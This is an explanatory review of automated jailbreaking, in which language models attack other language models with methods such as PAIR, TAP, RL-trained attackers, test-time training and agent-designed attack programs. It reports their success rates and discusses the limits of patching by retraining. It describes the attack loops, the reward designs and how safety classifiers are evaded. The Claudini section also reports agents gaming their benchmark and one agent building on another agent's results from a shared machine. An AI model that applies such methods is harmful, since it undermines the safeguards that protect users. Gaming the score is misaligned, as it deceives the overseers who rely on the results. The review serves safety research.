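# Language models that jailbreak other language models, and the limits of patching by retraining

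## What jailbreaks are and how models are trained to resist them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training taught it to refuse. At first people wrote jailbreaks by hand and shared the ones that worked, but language models can now write, test and improve them. Developers respond with patches, which are changes meant to stop a known attack, either in the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or in the system around the model. People disagree about whether patching can keep pace, and much of the disagreement stems from how models learn to refuse.

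### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer feeds the model text from across the internet, often several terabytes, and adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit that text. Filters remove only some of the worst material beforehand. The model still needs further training to become a chatbot. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that a model at this point would produce "plausible internet content", much of it unsuitable.

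Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of the conversations they want, then give it difficult requests and change the weights to make bad replies less likely. In the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Refusing is one of the behaviours a model learns during post-training.

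Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not erase what it knows. "It's not as if you're removing the information about how to build bombs," Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told Science News. Cleaner pretraining data would help only so far, because a model trained only on chemistry textbooks could still explain how to poison someone unless it also learned to decline such questions.

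*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces two weaknesses in this arrangement to the training itself. First, developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and penalise it for refusing harmless ones, so a prompt can exploit the conflict between helping and refusing. Second, pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to attacks that combine several techniques, each of which a model can resist when it is used alone.

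### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot not to write mocking poems about private individuals. A user who words a request so that the chatbot writes one anyway has jailbroken it.

Suppose a company instructs a model to translate whatever users paste in. A user pastes in text containing an instruction to write computer code instead, and the model writes the code. The pasted text is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an instruction that conflicts with those of its developer or user. An injection therefore requires a trusted instruction to override. Safety training has not failed here, since an ordinary chatbot would write the code for anyone who asked. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, uses this as one of its examples. It defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works.

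*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes indirect injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or document that a model later reads while working for someone else. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of an injection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that injections work because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text with no enforced boundary between them. It adds that injections and jailbreaks are often combined. An injection that takes over an agent, a model that acts through software tools, can then make it do something unsafe.

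People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In July 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote about a jailbreak paper under the heading *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to conflating the two in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024).

This difference matters when judging retraining, because the strongest evidence that retraining works concerns injections. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model built to find weaknesses in the company's other models. OpenAI used it for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks made against it so that it learns to resist them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this made GPT-5.6 much more robust to prompt injections. But resisting injections requires a model to learn whose instructions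 count, while resisting jailbreaks requires it to learn which requests to refuse, even from the person it is supposed to obey. Success against injections may carry over to jailbreaks, but this has to be shown.

### Who takes part, and with what access

An automated attack usually involves an attacker model that writes the prompts, a target model that receives them, and a judge model that scores whether each reply counts as a success. A single model can fill more than one of these roles. The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or harmful requests that succeed. If an attacker tries ten prompts for one request and one of them works, the rate is 10% of attempts or 100% of requests.

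An attacker's access to the target model matters as much as their skill. An attacker with black-box access can only send the model messages, called queries, and read its replies. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and can use them to calculate how a small change in the prompt would shift the probability of each possible reply. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download and run.

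Keeping a model's weights secret gives it only limited protection against jailbreaks. In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that made the models comply with forbidden requests when added to them. Computing a string this way requires the weights, but using the finished string does not, and ChatGPT, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and Claude also complied when the team pasted the strings in. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had started with Meta's open chatbot before one of them decided to try ChatGPT. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a co-author, suggested to an audience that August that the strings work across models because all these models learn from large parts of the same internet.

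### How models came to attack models

By then, language models had been attacking other language models for more than a year. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to find a chatbot's faults before its users did, without having people write every test by hand. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Their target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, writing questions for the chatbot to answer, and a smaller version of Gopher judged whether each reply was offensive.

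Researchers first gave the attacking model a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions. It generated half a million distinct questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every offensive reply. This raised the share of offensive replies above 40%, but by then the attacker was mostly repeating one theme that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

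These were not strictly jailbreaks, because the Gopher chatbot was a pretrained model with a hand-written prompt to set its manner and had no refusal training to get past. But in early 2022 Perez and colleagues warned that outsiders could use the same method to attack commercial models automatically and on a large scale, and would need only one success, while the defender has to stop every attack. They also pointed out that a developer has advantages, since it can query its own model without limit, has the weights and the training data, and can find and repair faults before release. They proposed training the attacker and the target together, so that each round of failures could be used to retrain the target.

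A year later, the target models did have refusal training. In *MasterKey*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model specifically to jailbreak them. They started with 85 jailbreak prompts written by people and had ChatGPT rephrase them to enlarge the collection. They then used the collection to train Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model of modest size, to continue and rewrite such prompts. In the last round of training, they ranked the rewritten prompts by how many target models each one jailbroke.

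The system, called Masterkey, then rewrote each of the 85 prompts ten times, and the team tried the results with 20 forbidden questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. On average, 21.58% of queries succeeded, against 7.33% for the original prompts. The success rate was about 44% on GPT-3.5 and about 14% on each of the others. The gain was more striking on Bard and Bing Chat, where the original prompts had worked less than 1% of the time. Without the special training, Vicuna wrote worse prompts than the ones it started from in nearly every test, so the skill came from the training. The team counted a query as a success if the chatbot tried to answer, and did not check whether the answers were correct.

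Deng and colleagues also timed the replies of Bard and Bing Chat. Some replies stopped so early that the team inferred a filter was checking the text as the model produced it. Masterkey therefore had to get past more than refusal training. Developers can add keyword filters or a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for forbidden content, and they can update these without changing the original model's weights.

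The best-known claim about Masterkey comes from a news release by NTU Singapore (2023), the lead researchers' university, which announced an attacker that could "create new jailbreak prompts even after developers patch their LLMs". The paper's evaluation tests how well the prompts work, what each stage of training adds and whether the prompts still work when translated into Chinese, but it does not compare a chatbot before and after a patch. The companies did patch their chatbots after the team told them of the findings, according to the researchers quoted in Vice's *This AI Chatbot is Trained to Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, but the article gives no success rate for Masterkey after that. In 2023 the university's claim was still a prediction, though a reasonable one, because an attacker can always train again on whatever still works.

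*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that involves no training. Persona modulation means steering the target into playing a character who would go along with the request. Doing this by hand is slow, so the researchers wrote one prompt that had GPT-4 act as an assistant, inventing the characters and writing the prompts. GPT-4 did this in one pass, without seeing how the target responded. For each of 43 categories of forbidden content, the researchers collected 45 replies from each target, and GPT-4 also judged the replies.

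The share of replies judged harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B. Generating the 45 replies for a category cost less than $3 and took less than ten minutes. The often-repeated figure that AI makes such attacks up to 25 times faster comes from a different version of the attack, in which a person corrected GPT-4's work along the way. That version took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for a purely manual attack.

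By the researchers' own standard, the true rates are higher than these, because the judge missed about a third of the replies they had labelled harmful. But many of the requests were mild. For the category of advocating genocide, for example, GPT-4 wrote a question about population control. The attack was also much better at extracting offensive opinions than dangerous instructions. Averaged over the three targets, it drew xenophobic text 96% of the time but help with malware only about 10% of the time.

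### Cheap attacks, and the doubt about repairs

One claim that came out of this work and the publicity around it is that automation makes attacks cheap. The 2023 results support this for the models of that year. Shah and colleagues spent a few dollars per category, and Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, told Metz (2023) of the New York Times that one could quickly make "as many of these attacks as you want".

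The other claim, that retraining cannot keep up, is much harder to pin down. Most of the early statements are about whether patching can ever be complete. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote that it was unclear whether providers could ever fully patch such behaviour, a line Willison (2023) highlighted the day the paper appeared. Schneier thought OpenAI could patch the particular string in the paper but that there were "infinitely more where that came from". Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Science News that "it's never possible to patch every hole". Rusheb Shah was more careful, saying in Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots* that getting harmful personas down to zero was "probably unrealistic" but that it was worth asking how close developers could get.

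The idea that retraining costs too much has a separate origin, since none of these people said it. In August 2023, when some 2,200 competitors at the DefCon hacker convention attacked eight language models, the Associated Press warned in a story in Fortune (2023) that fixing the flaws would "take time and millions of dollars". The story did not break down the sum, and the flaws included racial and cultural bias as well as jailbreaks. Later, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM called for safety mechanisms that work "without requiring full model retraining", as though full retraining were the normal way to fix a model. Retraining can mean anything from a short fine-tune to a new pretraining run, at very different prices.

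"Retraining cannot keep up" can mean that retraining takes too much computing power or that each fix covers too little. It can also mean that fixes damage something else in the model, arrive too late, or never reach the copies people have already downloaded. A developer with ample computing power could still find that every fix is too narrow, or could find a fix that works well but have no way to install it on copies of an open-weight model already running on other people's machines.

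## How one language model searches for jailbreaks in another

A patch protects a model only until an attacker finds another jailbreak, so the speed of the search matters. In the 2023 experiments with Masterkey and with personas, the attacker model wrote its prompts without seeing how the target had replied to earlier ones. Most attacker models since then see the replies and work in a repeated cycle of attempt and score, which Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes as a familiar pattern.

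### The basic loop

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set out this loop as an algorithm called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. It uses an attacker model A, a target model T and a judge J. The person running it supplies an objective O, which describes the forbidden content, and a maximum number of steps K. The program also keeps a history C, which starts empty. Step k goes as follows:

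1. The attacker writes a prompt from the objective and the history: Pₖ ∼ A(O, C).
2. The target answers that prompt: Rₖ ∼ T(Pₖ).
3. The judge scores the pair: Sₖ = J(Pₖ, Rₖ), which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
4. If Sₖ = 1, the program stops and returns Pₖ. If not, it adds (Pₖ, Rₖ, Sₖ) to C and starts the next step.

The sign ∼ means that the left side is a sample, since a language model can answer the same input differently each time.

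The attacker reads the whole history and writes a short assessment of what it has improved along with each new prompt. The target receives only the current prompt, as if from a new user, so it has no record of the earlier attempts. Neither model's weights change, so anything the attacker learns is stored only in the history, which the program deletes when the run ends.

In this invented example, a judge grades replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. The first prompt gets a flat refusal, which scores 1. The attacker identifies what the target objected to and reframes the request. The target then answers in general terms but leaves out what the objective asks for, which scores 4. The attacker keeps the new framing and changes the rest of the prompt. The third reply scores 10, which ends the run. A judge that gives only 0 or 1 would have scored the replies 0, 0 and 1, so the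 attacker would have had to identify the partial success from the text of the second reply.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each request, with three steps in each, so one request used at most 90 queries. They chose many short runs over a few long ones because jailbreaks mostly turned up at the first or second step, and in runs of more than 50 steps the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. Without the assessments, success against Vicuna-13B fell only from 93% to 87% of requests. PAIR's success seems to come more from making many fresh starts than from learning from refusals.

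PAIR's published success rates are out of date because they were measured on models from 2023 and early 2024. It found jailbreaks for 88% of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-13B, 73% on Gemini Pro and 48% on GPT-4. The rate was only 4% on Llama 2, and two Claude models had rates of 3% and 0%. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. The judge used for these figures was strict. In a check against human labels, it wrongly counted 7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks but missed 47% of real jailbreaks.

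PAIR impressed people at the time because it was fast and inexpensive. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the Carnegie Mellon string attack of July 2023, needed the target's weights and about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR worked without the weights and with far fewer queries, and a successful attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents.

### Branching and pruning

PAIR follows one line of revision in each conversation, so a bad second prompt can spoil the third. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built on PAIR, the attacker writes several variations at each step and the program keeps the promising ones. Each round has four parts:

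1. For every prompt still in play, the attacker writes b variations.
2. An evaluator model deletes the variations that no longer ask for what the original request asked for. The target never receives these.
3. The target answers the rest and the evaluator scores the replies. If one is a jailbreak, the program stops.
4. Otherwise the program keeps the w highest-scoring prompts and drops the others.

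The team set the number of branches per prompt (b) to 4, the width limit (w) to 10 and the maximum number of rounds to 10. Without the width limit, there would be 16 prompts after two rounds and more than a million after ten. PAIR is the special case in which b is 1 and nothing is deleted.

With the invented request again as the goal, the attacker writes four variations, and the evaluator deletes one that has drifted into a harmless question. The target's replies to the other three score 1, 4 and 2. TAP can keep up to ten prompts, so it keeps all three, and the attacker writes four variations of each. The evaluator deletes two of the twelve, the target answers the other ten, and one reply scores 10. TAP has used 13 queries. It has also followed up the prompts that scored 1 and 2, which would have been useful if the one that scored 4 had not led to a jailbreak.

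Mehrotra and colleagues tested both additions on GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. The full method jailbroke it for 84% of 50 requests, using an average of 22.5 queries per request. Without branching, the rate fell to 48%, even though the team ran that version 40 times and counted a success in any run. When the team stopped deleting off-topic prompts, the rate was 72% and the average number of queries more than doubled, to 55.4. The extra queries gave fewer successes because off-topic prompts could fill all ten places allowed by the width limit and displace the on-topic ones.

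TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 60% for PAIR, and on 94% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 78%. Neither method often succeeded against Llama 2. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests but needed 116 queries per request, about four times as many as on GPT-4.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

In PAIR and TAP, each prompt has to contain the entire attack because the target sees no earlier messages. A multi-turn attack continues a single conversation and uses earlier exchanges to prepare for later ones. The target's reply to message qₜ is now rₜ ∼ T(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before qₜ. No single message has to reveal the attacker's goal.

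Li, Wulianghai and colleagues reviewed 45 such methods in August 2026. (Their paper and the classification of injection attacks in the previous section are both titled *SoK*, for "systematization of knowledge".) They sort the methods by how the attacker pursues the forbidden request. Some start with harmless messages and escalate towards the request. Others keep the request fixed and revise the strategy between turns. Branching attacks run several conversations at once and use the results of each to guide the others. Session-splitting attacks divide the request among separate conversations and combine the answers outside them. A method can use several of these approaches. The review classes TAP as a branching attack, although TAP sends its target only single prompts.

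In controlled tests on escalating and strategy-revising attacks, the multi-turn *SoK* found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised its intent than on matched increases in conversation length or number of queries. The review did not run such tests on the branching and session-splitting methods.

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static multi-turn attackers, which write all their messages before the conversation begins, from interactive ones, which write each message after reading the last reply. A static attacker cannot adjust its later messages if one fails. It also keeps sending messages after it has succeeded, which is wasteful and may cause the target to start refusing again. Interactive attackers avoid these problems, but most need a judge to score the replies during the conversation and determine when to stop. Running the judge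 costs money, and its scores vary slightly between calls, so a chance high score can end an attack before the target has been jailbroken.

In SEMA-Auto, the attacker decides before each message after the first whether to continue or stop, without using the judge. A model needs training to make this decision well, and most of the attacks that still work on the strongest models also require training.

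### Attackers that learn from rewards

The obvious way to train an attacker with reinforcement learning is to reward it when a judge decides that its attack succeeded. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained this way ended up repeating itself, because once one attack works reliably, the attacker earns no extra reward for finding another.

An attacker model that keeps repeating one successful attack is good enough for someone who wants a single jailbreak, but not for a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible and train on the attacks, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red. Training on thousands of copies of one attack teaches a model to resist that attack, but not necessarily others. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), attackers usually either repeat known strategies or produce new ideas that fail.

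Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both. They first had a language model produce thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply met it. Then they trained an attacker to reach those goals, with a reward made of four parts:

R = R(success) × R(example) × R(diversity) × R(length)

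The success term combines the answer to a question specific to the goal with the score of a general moderation model. The example term rewards the attacker for staying close to a sample attack written for that goal, which keeps attacks for different goals distinct. The attacker makes several attempts in a row at the same goal, and the diversity term gives it a larger reward when a new attempt differs from the most similar earlier one. The length term discourages the attacker from adding filler to make prompts look different.

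Multiplying the success and diversity scores prevents the attacker from neglecting either one. Suppose it can repeat an old attack with a success score of 1 and a diversity score of 0, or try a new one that scores 0.5 and 0.4. Adding the scores gives 1 for the repeat and 0.9 for the new attack, so the attacker would repeat itself. Multiplying them gives 0 for the repeat and 0.2 for the new attack, so the attacker would choose the new one.

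To measure diversity, the researchers turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two prompts can differ a lot in topic while using the same trick, so the researchers worked out which directions in the embeddings corresponded to the goals, removed them, and compared what was left. This rewards a change of style or tactics even when the goal stays the same.

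The attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5, trained against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained only to succeed did so in 96% of attempts, but its prompts were almost identical, with a diversity score of 0.02. An untrained attacker given a single example scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded in 1% of attempts. The full method succeeded in 79% of attempts and scored 0.14 for diversity. On diversity of style alone, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the attacker trained only to succeed.

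However, the 79% is the share of attempts whose replies the moderation model flagged as unsafe, and those replies often had little to do with the goal. When replies were judged by the goals' own questions, the method succeeded in only about 3% of attempts. The attacker had mostly learned to draw out unsafe text of any kind and ignore its assigned goal. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn more generally that an attacker can raise its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. Their attacker did better with prompt injections, where the goal's question was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded in 35% of those attempts, up from 2% before training.

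Multi-turn attacks bring a further difficulty. If a conversation of seven messages ends in a jailbreak, the training has to decide which of them deserve the reward. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the attacker make several attempts at the same request and compares each attempt's reward r with the average of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

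Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The simplest version gives every message in a conversation the same advantage. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that only a few turns drive success, so a shared advantage rewards useless messages in successful conversations and penalises good ones in failed conversations. For successful conversations, it masks one turn at a time to estimate how much that turn contributed. *MJ* (2026) instead compares attempts turn by turn, aiming for an attacker that needs training only once and that even a small model can run at scale. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) separately scores whether the attack succeeded and whether the prompt followed the intended strategy, then puts the scores on a common scale before adding them.

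SEMA-Auto learns in a similar way, but within one or two updates of plain reinforcement learning, the attacker either always stopped after its first message or never stopped. Feng and colleagues fixed this by first training the attacker on worked examples. Then, during reinforcement learning, they added a second signal after each reply to indicate whether stopping would have been correct.

Their results are among the few for the models of late 2026, and they show that older methods now succeed far less often than SEMA-Auto. The team ran eight attacks that involve no training, most of them multi-turn, on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With one attempt per request, none succeeded for more than 15% of requests on any of the three models, and the highest rate on GPT-6 Astra was about 6%. SEMA-Auto succeeded for 53.5% of requests on GPT-5.4, 66.0% on Claude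 Haiku 4.5 and 38.4% on GPT-6 Astra. These figures are for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that the team had not used in training. With ten attempts per request, SEMA-Auto's success rate rose to 91.8% on GPT-5.4 and 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers had to train a separate attacker against each model to get these numbers. Attackers trained only on Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, had little success against these models. Even training directly against the target could fail. The attacker from *Not All Turns Matter*, trained against GPT-6 Astra, reached only 3.8% on HarmBench.

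The learning can happen outside the attacker model. Help Net Security reports on a Capital One system that draws on a public collection of about 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 jailbreak tactics, which allows more than eight trillion combinations of one query and two tactics. A network with around 2,200 parameters learns from the evaluator's verdicts which combinations to try next and passes them to an ordinary attacker model. Over 10,000 trials, the success rate on three open-weight targets was more than double that of choosing combinations at random. Although the network is tiny, each set of trials took between 70 and 120 hours of GPU time.

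### Learning during the attack

Once training is over, the attackers described so far have fixed weights. If an attacker of this kind meets a request that its usual ideas cannot unlock, it can only keep sampling from the same ideas. Red-TTT, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, presented in October, goes on adjusting the attacker's weights while it attacks. (TTT stands for test-time training.)

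For each request, the program attaches a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the attacker. In each round, the attacker writes eight prompts, the target answers them, and the program scores the replies and trains the adapter for one step. Fifteen rounds make 120 queries. The program then discards the adapter, so the next request begins with the original attacker.

This is very little data to learn from, so Hu and colleagues made three changes. The first is to the reward. On a hard request, all eight replies may be refusals, and if each scores 0, the attacker has nothing to learn from. Red-TTT therefore also gives credit for partial compliance, such as a specific but incomplete reply, and reduces part of that credit when the prompt has drifted from the request. Another change is a small memory that carries the two best prompts from earlier rounds into each update.

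The remaining change is that Red-TTT concentrates on the best attempts, because an attack needs only one success. GRPO favours every attempt that does better than average. Red-TTT instead gives each prompt a weight proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward, scales the weights to add up to 1, and subtracts the average weight from each to get the prompt's advantage. If four prompts have rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 3, the average reward is 1.25, so GRPO would reinforce both the third and the fourth. With β set to 2, Red-TTT's advantages are −0.25, −0.25, −0.13 and +0.63, so it reinforces only the fourth. β rises from round to round, so the attacker explores at first and becomes more selective later.

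The attacker in the tests was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the targets were Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The team combined Red-TTT with three ways of writing prompts. For comparison, the same attacker made 120 attempts with its weights frozen. On average, the frozen attacker found a jailbreak for 55.9% of HarmBench requests, and Red-TTT found one for 72.4%. Red-TTT did better in all twelve combinations of target and prompt-writing method, by between 9 and 23 percentage points. In one combination, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT.

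Red-TTT was trained and tested with the same classifier, which could have inflated its results, but a second judge from a different model family ranked the methods in the same order. A more serious concern is that the method depends on all its parts. Replacing its special advantage with GRPO's, removing the memory or changing the number of rounds lowered the success rate from 66% to about 49%, the frozen attacker's rate. The method might therefore need retuning for a new target. The tests also included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

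Hu and colleagues also ran PAIR and TAP with the same budget of 120 attempts. PAIR succeeded for 10% to 18% of requests, depending on the target, and TAP for 5% to 25%. Both did far worse than independent attempts by the frozen attacker, which succeeded for 43% to 70%, so in these tests reading the history of failures helped less than simply trying again. The small attacker model may be part of the reason, since PAIR and TAP rely on the attacker to work out from a transcript what to change.

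### Agents that redesign the attack

In all these methods, people decided how the attack should proceed, including when to branch, what to keep in memory and how to score. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) leaves these decisions to a language model. This "meta agent", in this case GPT-5, writes whole attack programs. Each program takes a harmful request and may call an attacker model, the target and the judge in any order.

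The process starts with an archive of two human-written programs and their success rates. In each generation, the meta agent reads the archive and writes several new programs. The system tries them on a few requests and returns any error messages so the meta agent can fix its code. The system then runs a full test of the best program and adds it to the archive. Later programs can also use a record of failed prompts to avoid resending them.

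The team evolved programs against three small open-weight models. The best ones found jailbreaks for 96% of HarmBench requests on Llama 2 7B within six generations, 98% on Llama 3 8B within four and 100% on Qwen3-8B within two. The strongest method designed by people had reached 60%, 88% and 83%.

The programs also worked on commercial models that were not used in designing them. Their success rates were 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2, 96% on Qwen3-Max, 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5 (44% in the paper's text). PAIR scored much lower, with 38.5% on GPT-5.2 and 13% on Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed by people, scored 95.5% on GPT-5.1, 75.5% on GPT-5.2 and 47.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it beat AgenticRed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compared with the best existing method, the automatic design brought a clear gain on GPT-5.2 and little or no gain on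 the others.

In the same tables, PAIR has a success rate of 75% on Llama 3 8B, while Hu and colleagues measured 11% to 15% on the same set of requests. PAIR's success rate depends heavily on the attacker model, the judge and the settings used.

AgenticRed depends on human work more than the phrase "without human intervention" in its abstract suggests. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two starting programs, the search stopped improving after the second generation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the meta agent, the search never matched the results with GPT-5. The programs also resembled one another. In ten generations against Llama 2, all ten programs used attack templates and recombined parts of earlier prompts, both ideas from published research. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the meta agent having read that research in training.

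*Claudini* (2026) applies the idea to a different kind of attack. Here the agents rewrite string attacks such as GCG. The aim of such an algorithm is to find a string x that makes a chosen reply t as likely as possible, which means making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | request, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each piece of the reply, given the request, the string and the pieces before it. The agent writes algorithms that generate attack strings, rather than writing the strings directly. It gets 33 published algorithms with their results and a program that tests new ones under a fixed computing budget. It reads the results, writes a new algorithm, tests it and repeats the process. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of this work, and GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 did some of it.

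The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. An attack succeeded if the classifier passed a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 48% of these requests past the classifier. Two separate runs of the agent produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%. The published algorithms had achieved a lower loss than the agent's on the training request, but this advantage did not carry over to new requests.

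The second experiment tested prompt injection. The agent developed its algorithms on three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which served as surrogates (stand-ins for the real target). The algorithms had to make these models output random sequences, a task unrelated to safety. The researchers then ran them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had been adversarially trained against injections. The agent's best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm reached 82% after careful tuning.

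Both stages need white-box access. The agent needs the weights of a surrogate model to develop an algorithm, and anyone who uses that algorithm against the real target needs the target's weights too. The algorithm carried over between models, but it has to compute a new string for each one. *Claudini* therefore does not show that an agent can break a closed chatbot this way. The attack mainly threatens open-weight models and classifiers that companies build on them.

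The agents invented little and made most of their progress by combining published algorithms and adjusting their settings. When Claude started with only GCG, its final loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the string beyond the limit and search for lucky random seeds, which improved its score but not the algorithm. In another run, GPT-5.5 found Claude's solutions on a shared machine and started to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and rewound it.

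### Access, queries and the work left to people

| Design | Access to the target | Queries to the target | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Chao and colleagues | Messages and replies | At most 90 per request | Instructions for the attacker |
| TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues | Messages and replies | 12 to 29 per request on most targets, 116 on Claude 3 Opus | Instructions for the attacker and the evaluator |
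| Diverse attacker, Beutel and colleagues | Messages and replies | One per attempt, after training | Design of the reward |
| SEMA-Auto, Feng and colleagues | Messages and replies | About 3 per conversation on older and smaller targets, after training | Training requests and reward |
| Red-TTT, Hu and colleagues | Messages and replies | 120 per request | Reward and a way of writing prompts |
| AgenticRed, Yuan and colleagues | Messages and replies | Fewer per success in later generations | Two starting programs |
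| Claudini, *Claudini* | Weights | A computing budget replaces the query count | 33 starting algorithms and supervision |

The query counts in the table exclude training. SEMA-Auto needs only a few messages per conversation because it has already practiced in many conversations with its target or a similar model. A company that monitors its traffic would be more likely to notice the training than the attack. Red-TTT does all its training during the attack and has to train again for every request. It also needs an attacker model whose weights the user can change, which in practice means an open-weight model.

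People don't have to invent jailbreaks by hand in any of these designs, but they still have to choose the judge and the reward that determine what counts as success, and the attackers exploited mistakes in both. Most of the ideas also still come from people, through the starting programs and the published research. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can take over some of the planning.

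Because of these differences, a patch affects some attacks more than others. A finished prompt can stop working from one day to the next. PAIR, TAP and Red-TTT start from scratch with each request, so they can attack a patched model as they would any other, though they may need more queries. A patch can do more damage to an attacker that relies on prior training. The attackers trained on Llama 3.1 had little success against the frontier models until Feng and colleagues trained them again, so attackers may need retraining too.

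## Which models make effective attackers, and what an attack success rate counts

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) removed most of the program that surrounds the attacker model in PAIR and TAP. They gave a reasoning model written instructions, connected it to a target and let the two models talk. The overall success rate was 97.14%, but this is not the chance that an attack works, and the same experiment also produced a success rate of 2.86%.

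### Four reasoning models against nine targets

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The targets were nine models widely used in 2025. Grok 3 wrote 70 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime, poison and weapons, and the researchers checked them by hand. They put each request into the attacker's private instructions as a goal, with advice on persuasion and handling refusals, and never sent it to the target as written. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns. Each attacker tried all 70 requests on each target, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

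Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as a jailbreak. The researchers averaged the three scores, so presumably all three judges had to give a 5 for a reply to count.

| Model | Role | Requests with a top score, out of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87.14% |
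| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
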